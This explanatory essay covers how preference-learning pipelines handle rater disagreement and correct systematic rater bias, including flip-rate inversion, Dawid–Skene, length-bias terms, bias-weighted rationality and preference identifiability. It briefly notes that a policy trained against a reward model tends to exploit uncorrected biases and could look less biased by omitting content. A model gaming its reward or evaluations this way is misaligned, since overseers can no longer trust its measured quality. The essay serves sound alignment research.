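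The reward models do not necessarily correspond to real groups of people, because different groups can produce the same vote shares. Suppose half the raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50–50. The same splits would appear if half ranked them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B, even though everyone's second choice would then be A instead of B. Labelling one of the reward models "conservative users" would therefore require evidence from outside the votes.

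Recording who cast each vote helps with this but raises the cost. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* concludes that learning the average reward reliably and with little data requires individual reward models, which are expensive to train and store. Using fixed demographic groups is cheaper, but people in the same group often disagree, and small groups supply little data. Halpern and colleagues keep the number of reward models small because extreme personalisation could reinforce people's biases and create echo chambers.

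Training separate models for different raters works poorly when the disagreement comes from error. If the votes on a program split because some raters missed a bug, a model trained for those raters would keep giving them buggy programs. A developer also cannot leave rules about harmful requests to users' tastes. Personalisation is easiest to defend for length, format, tone and style, because these choices affect nearly no one but the user.

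## Correcting for systematic bias

Keeping disagreement visible doesn't help when nearly all raters make the same mistake. A developer who decides that a preference is a mistake can try to correct for it with a formula, but every such formula depends on an assumption about how raters go wrong. The simplest assumption is that all raters misclick equally often, and the most ambitious is that a language model can identify which judgements are biased.

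### Random flips at a known rate

Suppose 80% of raters prefer answer A, but one vote in five lands on the wrong answer at random. A then receives 68% of the votes (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If $p$ is the true share, $q$ the recorded share and $\varepsilon$ the flip rate, then

$$q = (1-\varepsilon)p + \varepsilon(1-p), \qquad p = \frac{q-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

and the second formula gives back (0.68 − 0.2)/0.6, or 80%.

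Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, built this inversion into DPO, and it works for reward models too. For a vote recorded for A, they replace the ordinary loss $L(A \succ B)$ with

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(A \succ B) - \varepsilon\,L(B \succ A)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Averaged over the random flips, this equals the loss from the unflipped votes. A common alternative, label smoothing, uses a plus sign instead of the minus and omits the division. In the example, the model's target share for A becomes 61%, which is further from 80% than the recorded 68%. Label smoothing can prevent overconfidence, but it doesn't undo the flips.

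The correction needs more data. In Chowdhury and colleagues' analysis, the bound on the policy's error grows by a factor of $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$, so keeping the same bound takes 2.8 times as many votes at a flip rate of 20% and 25 times as many at 40%. The correction also needs an accurate flip rate. A developer who assumed 10% in the example would estimate A's share at 72.5%, and one who assumed 30% would estimate 95%. Chowdhury and colleagues treat the rate as known in their theory and suggest tuning it by cross-validation in practice. Their method performed better on noisy labels than ordinary DPO or label smoothing, but they had added the noise themselves, in the form that the method assumes.

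Correcting for random flips can increase the error caused by systematic bias. In the earlier example of length bias, the better answer should win 60% of the votes but wins 35%. Correcting for a flip rate of 20% turns 35% into 25%, which is further from the truth. The formula never changes which answer is ahead as long as the assumed rate is below 50%.

A more flexible version allows different rates for the two kinds of error, such as raters who approve 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply it to AI judges, and it works the same way for people:

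$$\text{share of right answers} = \frac{a - f}{s - f}$$

Here $a$ is the share of all answers that raters approve, $s$ is the share of right answers they approve, and $f$ is the false positive rate. If these raters approve 75% of a policy's answers, about 70% of the answers are right. A developer has to estimate $s$ and $f$ from reference answers. The formula corrects only the total and does not identify which approvals were mistaken. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the formula becomes unstable when the denominator is small. For example, if raters approve 45% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, a one-point error in the approval rate moves the estimate by 20 points.

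### Raters who differ in reliability

A single flip rate gives careful and careless raters the same influence. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each person's error rates without knowing any right answers. They applied the method to patient records, where nobody could look up the true response.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe judge the same 100 pairs of answers. All three agree on 39 pairs. The other two outvote Ana on 15, Ben on 19 and Chloe on 27. The method starts by treating the majority's choice as correct, which gives Ana an accuracy of 85%, Ben 81% and Chloe 73%.

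The next step uses those accuracies to calculate how likely the majority is to be right on each pair. A vote from someone with accuracy $p$ multiplies the odds of the answer they chose by $p/(1-p)$. When Ana disagrees with Ben and Chloe, the odds that Ben and Chloe are right are (0.81/0.19) × (0.73/0.27) ÷ (0.85/0.15), or about 2 to 1. Ana therefore gets a third of the credit on each of those pairs when the method recalculates everyone's accuracy. The two steps alternate until the numbers stop changing.

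| Who disagreed with the other two | Pairs | Chance that the majority is right, first round | Final round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 39 | 98% | 97% |
| Ana | 15 | 67% | 28% |
| Ben | 19 | 78% | 85% |
| Chloe | 27 | 90% | 93% |

The final accuracies are 90%, 70% and 60%, and Ana's vote now outweighs the other two combined. If the raters err independently at those rates, the method labels 90% of pairs correctly, compared with 83% for a majority vote. The method infers the accuracies from how often the raters agree with each other. Ana agrees with Ben on 66 pairs and with Chloe on 58, while Ben and Chloe agree on only 54, as one would expect if Ana were usually right.

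The full method gives each rater a confusion matrix, a table of how often they choose each label for each correct label. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) notes that this method often overfits small datasets. The version with one accuracy per rater is the random-flip model with a separate flip rate for each person. Both versions need pairs labelled by several raters, which many preference datasets lack.

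*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) compares Dawid–Skene with majority voting in a simulation with twelve raters, two of whom were usually wrong. Dawid–Skene scored 88.2% against 81.2% for majority voting with three raters per item, and 97.0% against 91.0% with seven. When mediocre raters replaced the two bad ones, the advantage shrank to 3.0–3.5 points, so much of the benefit came from detecting raters who were usually wrong.

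### When most raters share the error

The Dawid–Skene method assumes that raters' mistakes are independent of one another, given the correct answer. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024), a review of such methods, calls this the key assumption, but it does not hold when raters share a bias.

Suppose Ana is still right 90% of the time, but Ben and Chloe each pick the longer answer 95% of the time, regardless of its content. The longer answer is better in 60% of pairs, so Ben and Chloe are right only 59% of the time. But they agree with each other on about 90% of pairs, while Ana agrees with each of them on only 57%. The method therefore estimates that Ben and Chloe are 95% accurate and Ana 58%, which are the rates at which they pick the longer answer.

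Adding raters who share the same bias would make the problem worse. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, prove that methods that assume judges err independently can keep getting a fixed share of labels wrong however many judges vote, even if each judge is better than chance. In an example with three judges, such a method is nearly certain of the wrong label even though it is given each judge's true accuracy. Their alternative adds a term for each pair of judges that tend to vote together, so redundant agreement counts for less. It did better than the older methods on three real datasets with six AI judges. Dependence seems severe among AI judges, since *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine provided only as much information as 2.0 to 2.4 independent judges.

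Checking a label repeatedly has the same weakness. Suppose a label has a 50% chance of being right, and each checker approves 80% of right labels and 20% of wrong ones. After five approvals, a method that assumes the checks are independent puts the chance that the label is right at 99.9%. But if there is a 30% chance that the checkers share a bias that makes them approve this label 80% of the time even if it is wrong, five approvals raise the chance that it is right to only 77%, and more approvals cannot raise it above that.

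Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, jointly track whether a label is correct and whether its checkers are biased, and use this to decide when to stop requesting checks and get a new label or a final ruling instead. In simulations where shared bias made repeated checks unreliable, this reduced the combined cost of errors and checking by an average of 4.65% compared with tracking the two separately. The improvement is modest, and the method requires knowing how often biased and unbiased checkers approve a wrong label. Without some reference answers, a developer would have to guess those rates.

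Differences in expertise can also violate the Dawid–Skene assumption, even without bias. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) gives an example in which half the items suit one group of experts and the rest suit another. As the number of items grows, majority voting reaches the right labels much faster than Dawid–Skene. This is another reason to measure accuracy separately for each subject.

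### Adding the bias to the choice model

If a developer knows which feature distorts raters' choices, the choice model can include it. For length, the formula becomes

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r_A - r_B + \gamma(\ell_A - \ell_B)\big)$$

where $\ell$ is the length of an answer and $\gamma$ is the size of the bias. After training, the developer drops the last term and scores answers by $r$ alone. In the earlier length example, this turns the better answer's deficit of 0.6 back into a lead of 0.4.

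The votes alone can't determine $\gamma$, though, because the reward model takes the whole answer as input. It can learn to reward length inside $r$, leave $\gamma$ at zero and fit the votes equally well. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) addresses this by splitting the reward into a quality part and a part proportional to length, adding an explicit length penalty to the training loss, and balancing the training pairs by length. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) instead corrects the scores of a trained reward model for simple features, including length, the number of paragraphs, exclamation marks and bold text.

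These corrections can remove credit for real quality when longer answers win partly because they contain more useful information. Suppose answers that are 100 words longer win 73% of the time, which implies a lead of 1.0. If an editing test shows that 100 words of padding add only 0.4, the other 0.6 comes from useful content. Subtracting 0.4 correctly leaves the longer answer with a 65% chance of winning. Subtracting the full 1.0 would also remove the credit for that content. It is therefore better to estimate $\gamma$ with an editing test than with a regression on existing votes.

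The right correction for length may differ between tasks, since Chatbot Arena voters rewarded length in songs but not in professional emails. A constant penalty for assertiveness doesn't work, because it applies both to right answers, where a confident tone helps the reader, and to wrong ones, where it misleads.

A correction can increase the bias it is meant to remove. *One Bias After Another* (2026) applied a length correction to reward models already trained to reduce length bias. The correlation between length and reward rose from 0.37 to 0.44 in one model and hardly changed in another.

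### Weighting each judgement

The corrections so far leave out that the same rater may be biased on one question and reliable on the next. The rationality parameter, β, can allow for this:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\beta(r_A - r_B)\big)$$

With a reward gap of 2, a rater picks the better answer 88% of the time if β is 1, 73% if it is 0.5 and 50% if it is 0. The parameter becomes useful when it varies between judgements. Using one value for everybody changes very little, because halving β and doubling every reward gives the same predictions.

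Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, have a language model estimate the probability $D$ that a cognitive bias influenced a judgement, and then set

$$\beta = \sigma\big(k(\theta - D)\big)$$

where θ is the threshold at which β falls to one half and $k$ controls how sharply it falls. With $k = 10$ and a threshold of 0.5, a judgement with a bias probability of 0.9 has a weight of $\sigma(-4)$, or 0.02, and one with a probability of 0.1 has a weight of 0.98. If three biased judgements oppose one sound one, the sound one then has about 95% of the total weight.

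For their larger dataset, Horter and colleagues used $k = 30$ and a threshold of 0.4, which comes close to discarding suspect judgements altogether:

| Probability of bias | Weight with k = 10, θ = 0.5 | Weight with k = 30, θ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.9999 |
| 0.3 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 0.7 | 0.12 | 0.0001 |

The probability depends on the answer the rater chose as well as on the question. An example is Tversky and Kahneman's well-known puzzle about Linda, a former philosophy student who cared deeply about social justice. Most people think Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A rater who avoids this mistake has given an especially informative answer, so the method keeps that answer's weight high.

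The experiments used two sets of questions with known answers. BRU has 205 questions about eight biases, and CogBias has about 29,000 cases covering 29 biases. Horter and colleagues reduced each question to a right answer and a biased one. They simulated all the ratings, imitating biased raters by marking the biased answer as preferred three times as often as the right one. ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking detected bias in BRU, and the much weaker Mistral-7B-Instruct detected it in CogBias after calibration with 20 labelled examples of each bias.

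On CogBias, the policy chose the right answer 42.4% of the time before training. Afterwards, its accuracy depended on the weights and on how many biased labels there were for each correct one:

| Biased labels per correct label | β fixed at 1 | β varied by judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Ordinary training made the policy choose the biased answer almost every time, and variable weights largely prevented this. General truthfulness, measured on a separate benchmark, did not fall significantly. With variable weights, the policy scored 49.2% on BRU, compared with about 10% after ordinary training. But random guessing between two options scores about 50%, and the test had only 21 questions, so this result shows only that the method stopped the policy from learning the bias.

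The improvement depended heavily on the detector's accuracy. For the 21 biases where the detector was more than 85% accurate, accuracy was over 80 points higher than with ordinary training. For the four where the detector was less than 55% accurate, accuracy was at most one point higher.

Given this dependence, it is unclear whether the ratings contributed anything. Each pair had one right answer and one biased one, so a detector that could identify the biased answer could have labelled the data without them. ChatGPT identified it in 98% of the BRU pairs. Horter and colleagues tested fixed and random weights, but did not compare their method with training directly on the detector's choices. They also used validation questions with known answers to set $k$ and the threshold for CogBias. On an ambiguous task, both answers may be unbiased, and a disagreement between the detector and the rater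 may only be a difference in taste. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism, but defend the method by arguing that it applies only where psychologists have long documented irrational choices.

In 2024, Shivam Singhal, Cassidy Laidlaw and Anca Dragan proposed a related change to the Bradley–Terry model in *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*. Their version adjusts for how closely a rater's feedback is expected to match the rater's true preferences, given limits such as missing knowledge. The resulting models gave more weight to factual accuracy than those from existing methods. According to Horter and colleagues, this approach estimates reliability from the difficulty of the situation, so it gives less weight to every judgement of a hard question, including correct ones.

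Horter and colleagues tested weights based only on the question, and accuracy fell to 9.4%, about the same as with ordinary training. The 2024 proposal needs some easy questions in the data, but all of their questions were traps with mostly biased labels, so this wasn't a fair test of it. If raters reward accuracy when they can check it and length when they can't, giving more weight to the checkable pairs teaches the reward model to value accuracy. This also avoids having an AI judge decide which rater was right.

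### Finding the wrong labels without a judge

Other methods try to infer each label's reliability from the preference data. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) assigns each pair its own flip probability. A label has no influence on training when that probability is 50%, and when it is higher, training can reverse the label.

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, give each comparison a weight $w$ between 0 and 1, and write the chance of the recorded label as

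$$w\,p_{\text{same}} + (1-w)\,p_{\text{opposite}}$$

where $p_{\text{same}}$ and $p_{\text{opposite}}$ are the chances that the true preference matches or contradicts the label. A weight of 1 accepts the label, 0.5 ignores it and 0 reverses it. Training starts with ordinary DPO and all weights at 1, then lowers the weights of labels that the policy strongly contradicts. With 10–30% of labels flipped at random, the policy's win rate didn't fall as the flip rate grew. It even beat DPO trained on the unflipped labels, so part of the gain probably came from something other than undoing the flips.

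Luo and colleagues also prove that a single label gives little evidence of whether it has been reversed. If half of all labels are reversed and the true reward gap for a pair is known, the best possible test misjudges whether the label is reversed 27% of the time at a gap of 1 and 5% of the time at a gap of 3. Identifying every reversed label among 10,000 requires gaps of roughly $\ln 10{,}000$, or about 9. On close pairs, which include many ambiguous ones, nobody can reliably tell a reversed label from an unusual but sincere choice.

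A bias shared by most raters could make this method reject the labels of careful raters. If most raters reward length, the first round of training will teach the policy to favour it too. The labels that contradict the policy will then be those of the few raters who preferred a shorter, better answer, and the method will discard or reverse them. The theory rules this out by assuming that the first round moves the policy toward better answers.

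### What choices can't reveal

Several of these models have a second solution, with the labels or rewards reversed, that fits the data equally well. In the Dawid–Skene example, accuracies of 10%, 30% and 40% would produce the same votes if every correct label were reversed. Luo and colleagues note the same symmetry in their model, and the formula with β gives the same predictions if both β and the rewards change sign. The method therefore has to start from the assumption that raters are right more often than wrong.

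Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a much more general result. They describe a person by a reward, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. We see only the actions. For any behaviour and any reward at all, some planner connects the two. A rater who always picks the longer answer could fit any of these descriptions:

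| What the rater wants | How the rater chooses |
|---|---|
| Long answers | Always picks the preferred answer |
| Short answers | Always picks the opposite of the preferred answer |
| Nothing in particular | Clicks on the longer answer out of habit |
| Accurate answers | Treats length as a sign of accuracy |

More observations don't help, because the result holds even if we can already predict everything the person will do. There is also no safe compromise, because whatever an AI system does, some reward consistent with the person's behaviour makes its shortfall at least half the worst possible shortfall.

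When theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the reward and the planner. The first three rows of the table are very simple by this measure. A realistic account of a person takes a much longer program because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates. Its exact opposite, which reverses both the wants and the planner, takes a program that is barely longer. Preferring simplicity therefore favours the absurd descriptions in the table's first three rows and can't separate the realistic account from its opposite. The proof requires a reasonable choice of programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann offer only informal arguments for their conjecture that realistic accounts are complex.

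People nevertheless often agree about what someone wants and when they have made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observing behaviour. They call these normative assumptions and say an AI system needs some too. They add that their result is "no reason for despair", since a few modest assumptions may be enough.

Reference answers can reveal raters' mistakes if we assume that raters wanted the correct answer. For example, a slow, careful check can establish which of two programs works, and a rater who preferred the other one made a mistake. A developer can measure how much length misled raters on checked programs and apply the same correction to unchecked ones. This also assumes that raters err in the same way on both, which is doubtful if the unchecked programs are harder. The method doesn't work for poems, which have no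 reference answers.

Other replies make an assumption about the bias. Some of the work that Armstrong and Mindermann cite estimates specific errors, such as giving too much weight to immediate rewards, together with what the person wants. They also describe an early attempt to learn the planner from data, starting from a model of someone who makes only random errors, and call it promising. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, study modelling what raters believe an AI system did. They work out when ambiguity remains even with such a model, and suggest ways to manage without an exact one. These assumptions can be wrong too, and Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a mistaken model can lead to disastrous decisions made with high confidence.

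A developer can also collect several kinds of feedback. Suppose a rater votes for long answers, but cuts the padding when asked to edit one and says in an interview that padding is annoying. The easiest explanation is that the votes were mistaken. Strictly, this doesn't escape the theorem, because edits and interviews are also behaviour, and we are assuming they reflect what people want better than quick votes do. Most people would accept that assumption, but it has limits. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which the order of questions changed how people described their own values, and in which people changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument.

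For a developer, the theorem is mainly a reason to write down the assumption about what raters want. It is easy to defend the assumption that raters want correct programs, but a claim that they would prefer shorter answers if they thought about it needs evidence from the raters.

### Checking a correction

To check a correction, a developer should divide the reference items into two sets, and use one to estimate the flip rates, bias terms or thresholds and the other only for testing. A correction tuned on the test items will look better than it is. For a length correction, it also helps to separate the pairs where the better answer is longer from those where it is shorter, as *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) does. These invented accuracies show why:

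| Reward model | Better answer is longer | Better answer is shorter | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Good correction | 80% | 76% | 78% |
| Overcorrection | 56% | 88% | 72% |

The overcorrected model has a higher average than the original, but it is biased towards short answers instead of long ones. With 200 pairs in each column, the margins of error are about 4 to 7 points, which is small enough to detect a change of this size.

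A useful control for methods that weight judgements is to shuffle the weights among the comparisons and retrain. If the shuffled weights help as much as the real ones, the benefit doesn't come from identifying biased judgements. When an AI judge sets the weights, the developer should also train a reward model on that judge's own preferences, to see whether the human ratings add anything.

A reward model that passes these tests can still fail in use, because training a policy against it tends to exploit any bias the correction missed. The developer therefore needs to train one policy with the correction and one without, and compare their answers. *Bias Fitting* reports a higher length-controlled win rate (an estimate of how often the policy would win if the answers were equally long) and better results on an instruction-following test. The instruction-following test is important because a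 policy could also look less biased by leaving things out. Ideally, people would judge the two policies' answers by the slow method used to produce the reference answers, since ordinary raters may still have the bias.

Error rates measured before training may also be out of date afterwards. In Wen's experiment with Chatbot Arena votes, the raters' false positive rate rose from 47% to 70%. Suppose they approved 90% of right answers throughout, and half of the trained policy's answers were right. They would approve 80% of all its answers, and the Rogan–Gladen formula with the old false positive rate would estimate that 77% were right. Getting the correct figure of 50% would require a new set of reference answers from the trained policy.

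If a correction fails these checks, improving conditions for the raters may help more than trying another formula. The developer can also use the comparisons to improve the example answers that a model learns to imitate. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, simulated unreliable feedback with small language models and people short of time, and found that this worked better than preference optimization. Matters of taste have no reference answers, so the developer has to ask raters whether they stand by the choices that the correction reversed.
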